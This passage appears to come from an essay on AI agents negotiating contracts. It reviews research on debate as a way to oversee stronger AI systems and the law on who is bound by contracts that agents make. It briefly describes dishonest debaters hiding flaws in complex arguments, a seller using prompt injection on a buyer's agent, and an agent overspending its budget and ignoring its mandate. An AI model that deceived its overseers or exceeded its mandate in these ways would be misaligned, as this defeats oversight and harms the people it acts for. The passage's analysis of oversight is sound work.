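A firm could make sure that its supervisor hears both sides of an argument, rather than relying on the supervisor to resist a one-sided one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may know much less than they do. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If an agent recommends a 60-clause contract and one clause would lose the firm money, the opposing agent can point to that clause, and the judge only has to read that one.

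Experiments provide some support for using debate to oversee agents. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. One would expect the opposite from the experiments with one-sided persuasion, and this result is the best argument for debate.

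Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for either answer. They clearly did better than judges who answered alone only when the debaters had read something the judge had not, and results on other tasks were mixed. This is fairly encouraging for negotiations, since a supervisor who hasn't read the agents' thousands of messages is in the same position as a judge who hasn't read what the debaters have.

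Debate can also help people judge disputed factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged Covid-19 claims about 10% more accurately after hearing two AI advisers debate than after hearing only one.

Oversight becomes less reliable when the supervised system is much stronger than its supervisor. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated success rates for four kinds of oversight game in which the system was 400 Elo points stronger than its supervisor. Debate did best but succeeded only about 52% of the time, compared with 9% to 14% for the other three.

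A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate to prevent this and proved that it works under certain assumptions. It is not yet known whether real arguments about contracts meet those assumptions.

The negotiation itself doesn't count as a debate, because the buyer's and seller's agents disagree about the price but usually both want a deal, so neither has much reason to argue against signing. The firm would need another agent instructed to find reasons to refuse. That means paying for at least three models and waiting for the verdict, which makes sense for a yearly supply contract but hardly for a $20 purchase. Debate also can't uncover facts that neither debater knows, so it wouldn't expose a false claim about a rival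 offer that nobody can check. The judge remains a possible weakness, since the order of the arguments swayed some of the models that judged Suttle and Lillis's court cases.

### Who is bound by the deal?

Legally, a principal can't escape a contract just because nobody read it. The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. The Act's definition of an electronic agent covers any program used to start or answer a transaction without human review. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule for cases where the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

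The uniform act was written on the view that such programs are tools and that the user is responsible for the results. Its official commentary also anticipates programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and leaves it to the courts to adapt the definition.

Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but ordinary contract law still determines its terms and whether a party can get out of it. Section 10 protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's software, for example by ordering 11 items instead of one. The person can cancel if the software offered no chance to correct the error. They must also report it promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. This protection doesn't cover mistakes between two agents. A buyer whose agent paid $900 on a $500 budget would have to rely on the general law of mistake, and would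 probably lose if the seller had no reason to know about the budget.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed each step. Unless the parties agree otherwise, each system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, and an unexpected result alone doesn't change this.

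Under a separate rule in the model law, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the party knew, or should have known, that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. A seller that used prompt injection to make a buyer's agent accept an absurd price would have trouble claiming it didn't know the price would surprise the buyer. The rule helps the buyer with a secret $500 budget much less. If the seller had seen a signed mandate with that limit, the buyer's case would be stronger, so a mandate may have some legal value even when the agent ignores it.

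Courts have little experience with disputes between two AI agents. IDM's *AI Agents Could Soon Be Making Deals With Each Other* cites the 2024 case in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for wrong information from its chatbot. The airline lost. However, the chatbot had been talking to a customer, and the tribunal based its decision on negligent misinformation rather than a contract made by the chatbot. The ruling still suggests that a company can't treat its software as a separate person when something goes wrong.

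Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people in charge must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where in general two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

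Most bargaining agents fall outside the rule because the high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for. The category includes certain systems used in employment, credit, education and essential services, as well as safety components of some regulated products. It doesn't include an agent that buys office supplies, but it probably includes an employer's agent that sets workers' pay, because it covers systems used to make decisions about the terms of employment.

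These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties start, an employer in the EU can let an agent negotiate salaries without meeting Article 14's requirements, although data-protection and employment law still apply.
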